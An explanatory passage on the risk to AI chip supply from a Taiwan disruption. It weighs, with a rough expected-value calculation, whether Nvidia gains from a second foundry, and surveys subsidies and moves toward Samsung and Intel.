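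In secret briefings, American security officials warned executives from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and other companies about China's plans for Taiwan, according to Mickle's New York Times investigation, *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. A confidential 2022 report for the US chip industry's trade association estimated that losing Taiwan's chips would cut US economic output by 11% and China's by 16%. It found that many large technology companies had enough chips for several months. Nvidia's finished stock would now last only about four weeks, so AI companies have less time than that report suggested.

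Mickle blames executives' focus on competition and profit margins. A rough calculation for Nvidia suggests that they had a reason. At the rate of its latest quarter, Nvidia earns about $350 billion a year in gross profit. Suppose the risk of a one-year closure in Taiwan is 3% a year, and a second source would save 5% of Nvidia's output. The expected benefit is:

$350 billion × 3% × 5% = about $0.5 billion a year

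If chips from a second foundry were slightly worse and Nvidia lost 1% of its sales as a result, its gross profit would fall by about $3.5 billion a year. On those figures, using the second foundry would not be worth the money. It would be more valuable if a closure lasted longer, and so would the very high prices for accelerators in a shortage make it more valuable. But Nvidia could not count on those prices, because the government might direct its chips to the armed forces.

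A working second foundry would benefit society much more than it would benefit Nvidia, because it would also protect cloud companies, AI developers and rival chip designers that had not paid for it. This is the best argument for subsidies. They would have to cover the extra cost of packaging and designing chips outside Taiwan, not only fabs that send their wafers back there.

Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, from early 2026, expects the chip shortage to change buyers' behaviour sooner than fear of war will. TSMC limits its investment because an empty fab would be a disaster for it, so cloud companies lose revenue when they cannot get enough chips. The essay argues that TSMC would expand faster only if Samsung or Intel could take business from it, so buyers should help those companies become serious competitors. This would also give buyers a second source for chips now made in Taiwan.

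Some companies have started working with chipmakers outside Taiwan. Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel and work with it on AI chips, and Tesla is buying chips from Samsung's Texas plant. Taiwanese suppliers are also preparing to produce abroad. "I don't think we have a choice," Tien Wu, chief operating officer of the packaging company ASE, said in September, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026).

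The incentive to find a second supplier could weaken before these efforts produce much. Getting a chip to work on another company's process can take years, and TSMC expects its own capacity to grow significantly in 2028 and 2029. If that ends the shortage, buyers will again have little reason besides the risk of war to pay for a second supplier.
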